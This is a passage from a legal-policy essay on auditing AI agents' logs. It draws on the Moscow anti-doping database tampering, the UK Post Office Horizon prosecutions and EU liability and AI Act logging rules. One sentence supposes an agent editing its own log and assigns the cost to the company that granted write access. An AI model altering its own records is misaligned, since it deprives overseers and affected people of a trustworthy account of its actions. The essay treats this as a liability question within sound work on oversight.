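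Small operators have more reason to worry. A secure logging system that costs £20,000 a year would be a bargain for the company in the table, but an operator that handles 50 such refunds a year has only £10,000 at stake, so it would do better to go without the system and lose every dispute. Justice Burton's complaint about futile records applies less to software, which can write an entry with far less work than a foreman with a stopwatch, but someone still has to store and protect the entries. The majority in 1946 let courts disregard trifling amounts of time, and a similar exemption for low-value actions would spare small operators much of the cost. It shouldn't cover an agent that can do serious damage in one step, however small the business that runs it.

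Yao would place the duty on the developer or deployer, which helps a small business if it rents an agent from a large vendor that controls the logs. It helps less when people run agents on their own machines, as users of the open-source agent OpenClaw often do. These users control the logging, so the burden might fall on an individual who doesn't know which records a court would want.

Deleting logs to protect privacy creates a harder conflict. The Advisory Committee's *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))* recognised that computer systems routinely delete information for reasons unconnected with any lawsuit, and that a party can lose evidence this way without being at fault. An agent's log may contain customers' letters, medical details or passwords, and there are good reasons not to keep those for years. Yao's wording counts selectively retained logs as evidence of a defect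 and makes no exception for a company that deletes them on a fixed schedule. Such a company would have to either record anything that might one day matter in court or accept someone else's estimate, a choice that Thomas called "untenable" in the Tyson case.

A narrower duty would ease the conflict. The law or the contract could list in advance the few fields that a later dispute is likely to depend on, and penalise only the loss of those. For the refunds, the company would keep the amount, the time and the manager's signed approval, and delete the customer's messages after 30 days unless someone had complained. It would still hold some personal data, since the approval has to identify the refund and the manager. And if a dispute depended on what the customer had asked for, the question would stay open because the messages had been deleted.

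## The Moscow anti-doping laboratory: a broken chain of custody

Even when a party hands over a record, someone may have altered it before it arrived. A chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. It links a urine sample in the laboratory to the athlete who gave it, or the copy of a file that an expert reads to the machine that wrote the file.

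American courts seldom exclude evidence because a link in the chain of custody is missing. In 2009, in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, the Supreme Court held that a defendant in a cocaine case had the right to question the analysts whose certificates identified the drug. The dissenters worried that prosecutors would have to call everyone who had handled a sample. The majority replied that gaps in the chain normally affect how much weight the jury gives the evidence, not whether it is admissible. Prosecutors can therefore choose which steps to prove, though jurors may doubt the steps they leave out.

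Under this approach, an auditor wouldn't discard an agent's log just because nobody noted who exported it. But the doctrine gives little guidance on how much weight to give a particular gap.

### Could the fault have caused the finding?

The World Anti-Doping Code, the rulebook that sports bodies around the world have adopted, has a more exact test for positive drug tests:

1. The tribunal presumes that an accredited laboratory followed the international standard for analysing and looking after samples.
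2. The athlete can rebut this by showing that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive result.
3. The anti-doping authority must then prove that the departure did not cause it.

The athlete has to prove the departure on the balance of probabilities, but only has to show that it could reasonably have caused the result. Suppose a technician forgot to sign a transfer form for a bottle whose seal is unbroken. The missing signature can't have caused a positive steroid test, so the result stands. If the technician instead had two athletes' unlabelled samples open on the same bench, a mix-up could explain the result, and the authority would have to rule it out.

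This test protects athletes from false positives, but it is little help against a laboratory that reports false negatives, because an athlete who doped has no reason to challenge a clean result. The Moscow laboratory, the only accredited one in Russia, took advantage of this. In 2016 Richard McLaren, a law professor investigating for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), found that when a first screening suggested doping, a deputy sports minister could order the laboratory to "save" the athlete. The laboratory then reported a negative result and falsified its own database to match.

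### Two copies of one database

The fullest account of what happened to that database is *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), a decision by three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database covering January 2012 to August 2015. It contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up. A screening result doesn't prove doping until a second analysis confirms it, so WADA wanted the raw measurements to separate real positives from false alarms.

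WADA had declared RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, non-compliant in 2015. It reinstated RUSADA in September 2018 on the condition that the agency obtain an authentic copy of the laboratory's data by the end of the year. A WADA team went to Moscow in December but couldn't agree on terms of access. A second team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019.

The 2019 copy was much better documented. WADA's team made it inside the laboratory, which Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal police agency, had secured in 2016 for a criminal inquiry. WADA disclosed no chain of custody for the whistleblower's copy. But someone had altered the 2019 copy. According to the findings published by the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019), the two copies matched in many respects, but hundreds of suspicious results were missing from the 2019 copy, and someone had deleted or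 altered the underlying measurements and documents.

WADA's experts then reconstructed what the laboratory's system administrator had done:

| Date | Actions on the laboratory's computers |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018, when WADA's first team arrived | Set the clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 database backups, overwrote free disk space with zeros and erased the logged commands |
| 1 to 9 January 2019 | Deleted 19,982 files and folders |
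| 8 January 2019 | Set the clock back to May 2015, swapped the database for an earlier version and deleted 632 database files |
| 16 January 2019, while WADA was copying the data | Set back the clock on a second server and overwrote its free disk space |

The false dates made the changes look as if they had been made in 2015, around when Grigory Rodchenkov, the director who later exposed the scheme, left the laboratory. On 8 January the administrator tried to restore the correct date but swapped the day and month, setting the computer to 1 August 2019.

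Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until other data overwrites them, so the experts could recover parts of earlier databases. A backup from 6 January contained incriminating results that were missing from one made on 9 January. A track and field athlete's recorded ratio of testosterone to a related hormone had fallen from more than 4:1, the level that triggers further investigation, to 2.3:1. A skater's confirmed result for furosemide, a banned diuretic, had disappeared, as had the confirmation of a curler's hormone ratio of more than 7:1.

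Someone had also deleted 25 of the laboratory's internal messages, inserted 10 and rewritten 3. In one, "Tim, we will soon be giving it" became a long note about faking dirty samples so that athletes and trainers would pay bonuses. WADA (2021) explains that the forgeries were meant to frame Rodchenkov by presenting the cover-up as a private extortion scheme. The rewritten message was too long for the original space, so the database had stored it in two pieces, and the experts saw no other message stored this way.

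### The explanations from Moscow

RUSADA accepted that the administrator had carried out the operations in the table but described them as maintenance that changed no test results. It denied that anyone had forged messages. The panel rejected the explanations, largely because of evidence from the computers themselves:

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The administrator deleted the backups to free disk space | About 93 per cent of the disk was already free |
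| The laboratory cleared out unnecessary files every January | The experts found no similar deletions in earlier years |
| Changing the clock was a remedy for an unstable system | A technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign of instability |

The administrator's silence mattered even more to the panel. WADA had stressed that the data must stay intact, and the panel found it implausible that anyone would do so much work on it for innocent reasons without telling WADA. The administrator also didn't testify. RUSADA's side said the administrator had severe pneumonia but supplied no medical evidence. The panel admitted the administrator's written statement but gave it very little weight, much as an American court might treat evidence with a gap in its chain of custody.

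RUSADA had a better argument against the whistleblower's copy. Nobody could document where it had been, so it might itself be a forgery, and WADA had withheld some of its files to protect a confidential source. The panel therefore began with evidence that didn't depend on the copy. Deleted logs recovered from the Moscow disks contained the original wording of the three rewritten messages. That wording matched the whistleblower's copy, so the panel was prepared to use the copy for the other 35 messages.

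WADA's lawyer asked RUSADA's computer expert how, even in theory, text from a forged copy could have got into the deleted space on Moscow's own disks. The expert asked whether the whistleblower might have had access, but the panel's president pointed out there was no evidence of this, and the expert had no other explanation. The match with material that a forger couldn't have reached made up for the missing paperwork. An auditor could check a leaked or informal copy of an agent's log the same way, by comparing it with fragments the company can't have planted to support it.

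RUSADA (2021) still rejected the findings as a one-sided assessment of the facts, but decided not to challenge the award.

### Consequences for the agency and findings about athletes

WADA didn't accuse RUSADA of altering anything. The Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory, and RUSADA had no power over the data. But the condition required RUSADA to "procure" authentic data, and interference by public authorities is not an excuse under the compliance rules. The panel therefore held RUSADA strictly liable. WADA had to prove that RUSADA had failed to meet the condition, but didn't have to prove that RUSADA was to blame.

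WADA asked for four years of restrictions and the panel imposed two, starting on 17 December 2020. The panel had no doubts about the tampering, which it said "could hardly be more serious". It considered two years proportionate, noting that WADA had only meant to cover one summer and one winter Games. Two years still covered Tokyo in 2021 and Beijing in 2022. Russia couldn't host or bid for the Olympics or world championships during that time, and the panel barred senior officials from attending them, with some exceptions. RUSADA had to pay a fine of up to $100,000 and, as a condition of reinstatement, contribute $1.27 million to the cost of the investigation.

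WADA also wanted Russian athletes to prove they weren't implicated before they could compete. The panel refused. Athletes might have had to search 23 terabytes of data for any mention of themselves. WADA had held one copy since 2017 and the other since January 2019, and could have passed on evidence against particular people. The panel excluded only athletes already under a suspension or similar restriction. Others could compete, but without Russia's flag or anthem.

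The panel reasoned that this didn't punish the athletes, because nobody had accused them of misconduct. Some of those athletes had told the panel how much the flag and anthem meant to them, and RUSADA objected to what it called collective punishment. The panel didn't find any individual guilty of doping on the basis of the tampering, but athletes who had done nothing wrong still bore some of the consequences.

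WADA had picked out 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples. In December 2019 the Russian news agency TASS reported in *WADA* that the tampering had made it impossible to investigate 145 of them. Inside the Games reported more carefully that WADA's investigators wrote that the tampering had "materially prejudiced the ability to pursue" up to 145 cases, and that a source close to WADA thought some could be saved. At least 153 cases didn't have this obstacle, but that doesn't mean those athletes had doped or that the evidence against them was sufficient.

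Evidence from outside the database could make a damaged case viable again. In April 2019 Russian authorities sent WADA 2,262 stored samples, and laboratories could retest some of them. But the panel concluded that nobody would ever know how many cheats had escaped.

Destroying the evidence probably helped some athletes escape punishment. A rule that presumed doping whenever data was missing would have caught more of them, but it would also have convicted people whose suspicious screening result was a false alarm and whose lost measurements could have cleared them. The athletes hadn't controlled the server. Without such a rule, though, the penalty for the record-keeper has to provide most of the deterrence. The panel's restrictions would have been the same whether the tampering had spoiled 5 cases or 145, so they gave nobody a reason to stop after the first few deletions.

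### Custody of an agent's log

An agent's log can pass through several hands before an auditor reads it. At each step, the auditor can ask which findings a fault there could have caused:

| Step | What the company should document | Finding that a fault could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Storage migration | Who moved the log, and the number of entries before and after | A refund has no approval, because the move lost the entry |
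| Redaction | The rule applied, the place of each removal and who holds the original | An approval doesn't identify the refund, because the software removed its number |
| Export | The search used, the dates and time zone, and who ran it | The agent made no refunds on 31 March, because the export stopped too early |
| Hashing | When someone computed the hash and who else received it | None directly, but a late hash can make an altered log look original |

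Suppose an auditor finds no approval for a refund, and the company shows that a migration that week lost entries. The migration could reasonably have caused the finding, so under the Code's sequence someone would have to rule it out before treating the refund as a violation. They could perhaps do this by checking a backup of the approval system. If the company shows only that nobody signed the export form, and the number of entries is the same before and after the migration, the finding stands. Lost entries can't explain a payment provider's statement that the agent paid the same refund twice, though a faulty import into the provider's own records might.

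Records are often hashed too late, after someone could already have altered them. A hash of WADA's copy, taken on 17 January 2019, would have protected the altered results along with the genuine ones. To protect entries before export, an outside party has to receive and timestamp each hash soon after the harness writes the entry, since an administrator can set back the company's clock. The list of commands run on the log server shouldn't be stored on that server, where the person who ran them can delete it.

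The Code's first step is harder to apply to agent logs. It presumes that laboratories followed good practice because WADA accredits them and they are supposed to have no stake in who wins. A company that runs an agent benefits from a clean log, and its storage is usually unaccredited. An auditor has no similar reason to presume that the log was safe before export, especially when the company relies on it to show compliance.

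The cases also differ at the second step, because the athlete points to a laboratory's error while the company points to its own failed migration. If the migration could explain the missing approval, the auditor should still mark the refund undecidable and report the lost entries separately, as in the email case.

### Who answers for tampering

A customer could adopt the rule that bound RUSADA by signing a contract that requires the company to deliver an authentic log, regardless of who stores it. Suppose an administrator at the company's cloud provider deletes 10 approval entries before the export, and the auditor can prove the deletion but can't recover the entries. The report should then find that the company failed to deliver an authentic log and that each of the 10 refunds is undecidable. It shouldn't conclude that the manager skipped those approvals, just as the panel didn't conclude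 that athletes with missing data had doped.

The two findings are harder to separate when the company ordered the deletion. The company is then both the record-keeper and the party whose conduct is in question, and its intent may support an adverse inference about the 10 refunds, as it can in American courts. Most of the Russian athletes were in a different position, since nobody had shown that they took part in the tampering. In an agent audit, their nearest equivalent is an employee or outside supplier whose actions appear in a log that someone else controls, and an inference against the company shouldn't automatically extend to them.

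Strict liability can be harsh. RUSADA's director general wrote that "we were betrayed", and the agency couldn't have stopped the police from altering a server. A small business that rents its agent from a large vendor may have almost as little control over the log, but it can usually choose another vendor or negotiate a right to recover its losses. RUSADA had neither option. Without strict liability, though, the customer would have to identify the culprit. WADA's investigators had spent at least 6,000 hours on the Moscow data by September 2019, and according to RUSADA's submissions, WADA admitted it still didn't know who had given the orders.

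The same clause would cover an agent that edits its own log. The company would pay the compensation, because the agent can't and the company decided whether to give it write access. To avoid the weakness in the Moscow penalties, the contract could make the payment rise with the number of actions that the tampering leaves undecidable.

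## Opposite presumptions in British and European Union law

Parties to a contract can agree in advance who pays for a tampered or incomplete log, but criminal defendants and people injured by products usually have to rely on the law's default presumptions. These are almost opposite in British and EU law. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly when it produced a record. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a court presumes that a product was defective if its maker withholds relevant evidence.

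### How the computer came to be presumed right

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases as a private prosecutor.

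Before 2000, a prosecutor had to show that a computer was reliable before using its output. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. It admitted a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only on two conditions:

1. There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
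2. The computer had been operating properly at all material times, or any fault could not have affected the document or its accuracy.

Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission of England and Wales. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office had supported the repeal. The courts then fell back on a rebuttable common-law presumption that the computer was operating correctly. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on the record has to prove that it was working.

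The Law Commission thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objects that the Commission reasoned from basic devices such as breath testers. An inspector can check a breath tester against a sample of known strength, but nobody in a village post office could run a comparable check on a network that exchanged transactions with thousands of other branches.

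### Records the sub-postmasters couldn't obtain

A sub-postmaster could see the branch's receipts and whatever the terminal displayed, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and its engineers' notes on known faults. To rebut the presumption, the accused therefore needed evidence held by the prosecutor's supplier. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that sub-postmasters lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to find faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of its data. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison.

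Many others never tested the evidence at a trial. Sub-postmasters had to declare accounts that balanced before they could start a new accounting period. Some who could neither explain nor repay a shortfall declared cash they didn't have, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft, for which its own investigator had found no evidence.

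About 550 claimants sued the Post Office, and their case brought out a fuller set of records. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that software faults had repeatedly caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the first version, such an entry could look as if someone in the branch had made it.

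The Post Office had at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which support staff described faults and how to deal with them. Another document recorded a 2010 meeting, shortly before Misra's trial, at which Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault affecting around 60 branches. They noted that wider knowledge of the fault could affect legal cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data.

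In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of 42 convictions. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a Horizon shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. Those 39 prosecutions had depended on Horizon being reliable, with no independent evidence that any money was missing. The court upheld the other three convictions because it found that Horizon's reliability hadn't been essential to proving them.

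Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported in October 2026 that 87 per cent of compensation claims had been settled, and that the government had announced an investigation into other software used before Horizon. One such program was Capture, which ran on individual computers. When Lord Beamish first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information about Capture, and campaigners needed former users' help to piece together how it worked. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records his complaint that the Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture appeal.

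### Why a usually reliable system can produce unreliable accusations

A presumption that computers work may be true of nearly all their records and still fail badly for the few that lead to a prosecution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches produce accounts each month. A software fault creates a false shortfall in 1 account in 1,000, and theft creates a real one in another 1 in 1,000. The software is then right about 99.9 per cent of the accounts. But each month brings 10 false shortfalls and 10 real ones, so

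share of shortfalls that are false = 10 / (10 + 10) = 50 per cent

If theft were ten times rarer, 10 of every 11 shortfalls would be false. A court therefore learns little from the software's overall reliability. It needs to compare how often the software produces this kind of result by mistake with how often people do what they are accused of.

The same holds for an agent's log. If a harness fails to record 1 approval in 1,000 and managers skip approval for 1 refund in 1,000, half of the missing approvals are logging faults, even though the log is correct for 99.9 per cent of refunds.

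### Attempts to change the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. The reform would not cover material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. An agent's log contains both kinds of material. The harness captures an email that the agent sent, but software generates the entry stating that a manager approved it.

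The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses, but its page still showed no outcome in September 2026. Meanwhile, peers tried to change the law through a bill on victims and courts. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, arguing in another debate published by Parallel Parliament that the presumption in effect reverses the criminal burden of proof in some cases. In March she proposed a milder version, which would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

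She withdrew both amendments, and UK Parliament (2026) lists the bill as the Victims and Courts Act 2026. Lord Arbuthnot told peers that the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The subject does not appear in its June minutes.

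The draft changes are much narrower than the amendments. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's agenda describes them as encouraging compliance with conditions that already exist in statute. One of these, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, applies when a computer's statement depends on information a person supplied. The side relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. That helps when someone has typed in a wrong figure, but in the Horizon cases the software itself could turn correct entries into a false shortfall.

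### The case for keeping it

Supporters of the presumption worry mainly about how many cases a change would affect. In 2024 the government argued that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. The rule committee discussed "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to establish in every case that a computer worked. A prosecutor might need an expert for each phone, till and camera in a shoplifting case, even if nobody doubted them. Baroness Kidron replied, in remarks collected by Parallel Parliament, that if computer evidence is so pervasive, the law can't leave it beyond challenge.

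The March amendment would have avoided most of that work, because unchallenged evidence would have stayed admissible. Other countries also manage with stricter rules. In the March debate, as recorded on Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister wrote that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence.

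The ministry's better argument was that the presumption wasn't the main cause of the injustice. New Law Journal reports that the ministry blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. Section 69 might not have prevented them. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills, without requiring a computer expert. The Post Office could probably have met the section 69 test with a confident statement from a Fujitsu employee, and a court that hadn't seen the Known Error Log would have had little reason to doubt it.

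But the two problems reinforced each other. The prosecutor could rely on the presumption, so it had less reason to investigate faults, and the accused needed those investigations to rebut the presumption. Jo Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working. Kidron asked the minister how people could contest a record without proper access to the system that produced it. Moving the burden of proof helps the accused only if the court can also see how the system failed.

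The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* describes both section 69 and the presumption as outdated, because police and prosecutors now use AI models whose outputs are uncertain. A model can run as designed and still identify the wrong person. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, also cites deepfakes as a reason for new conditions on computer evidence. A computer can store and display a fake recording while working correctly.

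### When an EU court presumes a defect

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, starts with access to the evidence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so an AI agent can count as a product. A person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that a defective product caused the damage. These articles govern missing evidence:

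1. Under Article 9(1), a claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal".
2. Articles 9(3) to 9(5) limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and require the court to protect trade secrets. Article 9(6) lets it order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate.
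3. Under Article 10(1), the claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.
4. Under Article 10(2)(a), the court presumes the defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
5. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes the causal link once it has established a defect, if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
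6. Article 10(4) covers cases that remain excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.
7. Article 10(5) lets the defendant rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a home assistant agent deletes someone's family photographs. The owner can show that the photographs existed, that the agent had access to the folder and that they disappeared while it was running. That should be enough to make the claim plausible, so the court orders the maker to produce its log. What follows depends on what happened to the log:

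| State of the maker's log | Effect under the directive |
|---|---|
| The maker has it and refuses to produce it | The court presumes a defect under Article 10(2)(a) |
| The maker produces it, but nobody outside the company can interpret it | The court can order a clearer version, and Article 10(4) may help the owner |
| The maker never recorded the session, although a safety law required the product to have a log | The court may presume a defect because the product broke a mandatory requirement |
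| The maker never recorded it, and no law required a log | No presumption arises from the gap alone, though Article 10(4) may still help |

Presuming a defect doesn't settle whether the agent deleted the photographs, because the owner might have deleted them from a phone. Article 10(3) would help the owner if loss of files is typical of the presumed defect. The maker could then respond with evidence from another source, such as the storage provider's records. If those records show that the deletion came from the owner's phone, the maker should be able to defeat the claim even though it withheld its own log.

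The phrase "at its disposal" matters most for incomplete records. A company can't disclose a log it never kept, so the presumption for withheld evidence doesn't clearly apply. Recital 46, which explains the directive but isn't binding on its own, partly fills this gap. It treats a product that lacks the means to log its operation as breaking a mandatory safety requirement, if EU or national law required those means. It doesn't cover a product whose working logger loses an hour of entries in a crash, because that product had the means to log.

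The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A shop that loses money because an agent issued unapproved refunds can't use it. It also wouldn't have covered the money that sub-postmasters paid to make up false shortfalls.

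### The 2019 proposal on missing logs

An expert group advising the European Commission had proposed a broader rule in November 2019, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. Producers would have to build logging into a technology when the information would typically be essential for establishing whether one of its risks had materialised. The duty would depend on cost, technical feasibility, the size of the risk, whether the information was available elsewhere, and the effect on other people's rights, including privacy.

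If the log was missing, or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to it, a court would presume whatever the missing information was needed to prove. A missing record of the agent's commands could therefore support a presumption that the agent caused the damage, not only that it was defective. The defendant could rebut the presumption. Under the group's approach, an operator that didn't control the technology's design but had to pay because of the presumption could recover the money from the producer that had failed to provide logging.

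This resembles how the burden shifts to American employers that kept no time records, except that the group's proposal wouldn't require the victim to prove part of the violation first. The presumption stays proportionate because it is tied to a specific piece of missing information. For example, if the log lacks the time of an action but nobody disputes the time, the gap has no effect.

The Commission took up part of the idea in its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, which would have covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. The Product Liability Directive does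 not let courts order a company to preserve its logs, so claimants must rely on national law for that.

### What the AI Act requires of a log

The EU's AI Act requires log-keeping only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets credit. This requirement usually wouldn't cover an agent that issues refunds. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on the market.

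Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep their logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

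Six months is short compared with the time people have to make a claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* describes a hypothetical dispute eighteen months after an agent acted. A company that had judged six months sufficient could have deleted the log a year before that dispute.

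The duties have also been delayed from their original start date of 2 August 2026. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Mahale points out that people have had a right under Article 86 since August 2026 to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, but the duty to keep logs that could support the explanation starts sixteen months later.

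The delay probably weakens the Product Liability Directive too. Until the logging duties apply, a claimant can't rely on a breach of Article 12 to raise the presumption described in Recital 46, though another safety law might require a log.

### Which records, and what follows from a gap

Even when Article 12 applies, it does not specify which records would settle a claim, because it lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no comparable list for recruitment agents. A provider could record each rejection but omit the document the agent relied on, which might leave an applicant unable to check whether the agent used a forbidden criterion.

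Technical standards should eventually supply more detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, went out for comment as a draft in 2025. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties partly because of "the delayed availability of standards", according to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, which Mahale quotes. Zhao and colleagues found in autumn 2026 that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging, and that none of the drafts they could read linked a particular claim to the records needed to settle it.

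Once the Commission cites a finished European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. For logging, they will presume that the system has suitable recording functions, but not that a particular month's log is complete.

An operator could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a log that it keeps on its own server and can rewrite. The Futurium post's author, who promotes a tool for signed receipts, argues that the article really requires records that a stranger can verify without trusting the operator. That standard would be useful, but the article doesn't require it.

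The Act also does not specify what an authority should conclude from a gap in the logs. Suppose a company's recruitment agent rejected applicants on a day whose logs are missing. The authority can ask for the logs and can fine a company that failed to keep them, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. But no article requires it to presume either that the agent discriminated that day or that it didn't. The authority could therefore report a breach of the duty to keep logs and classify the treatment of the applicants as undecidable, as in the email case.

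### Who gets protection from each rule

The English and EU rules differ in what they presume, as well as in whom they favour:

| | English criminal presumption | Product Liability Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Whoever relies on the computer record, usually the prosecutor | An injured individual | Mainly the public, through regulators |
| Who can obtain the record | The accused, largely through the prosecutor's duty to disclose | The claimant, by court order once the claim is plausible | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
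| What the rule presumes | The record is accurate | The product is defective, if the maker withholds evidence | Nothing about the agent's conduct |
| Main error it risks | Convicting an innocent person | Making a company pay for a sound product | Authorities treating the same gap differently |

The English rule applies to a record the court has, and the EU rule to one a party is withholding from it, so a legal system could have both. English civil law has long had something like the EU rule. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a goldsmith refused to return the jewel from a ring that a chimney sweep's boy had found. The court told the jury to assume the jewel was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it.

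Wrongly convicting a defendant is worse than wrongly holding a manufacturer liable. A manufacturer can insure against the cost of losing a product case or spread it over its customers, and it could usually have avoided the presumption by producing its evidence. Misra went to prison and had no way to produce the evidence Fujitsu held. Still, a harsh presumption can hurt a small developer whose records a hosting company has lost, which is a good reason to limit it to evidence the developer has or had a clear duty to keep.

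A strict rule does the least harm where someone can correct its mistakes quickly. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, proposes a check that blocks AI-written code from use if the record of how the agent wrote it is missing. If the code was fine, the company loses some time and can have a person review it or run the agent again. The check makes no finding that anyone misbehaved.

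Auditors of agents could also repeat the Horizon error, because an agent's log can be used to accuse a person. Suppose a shop's log shows that a manager approved ten fraudulent refunds, and the manager denies it. The employer owns the log and wants to dismiss the manager. If the auditor presumes that the log is correct, the manager has to find a fault in a harness that only the employer and its vendor can inspect. The auditor should instead ask for evidence from outside the log, such as the sign-in service's record of the approvals, and let the manager's side see the vendor's list of known faults. If neither is available, the report can state that the log attributes the approvals to the manager, but whether the manager made them remains undecidable.
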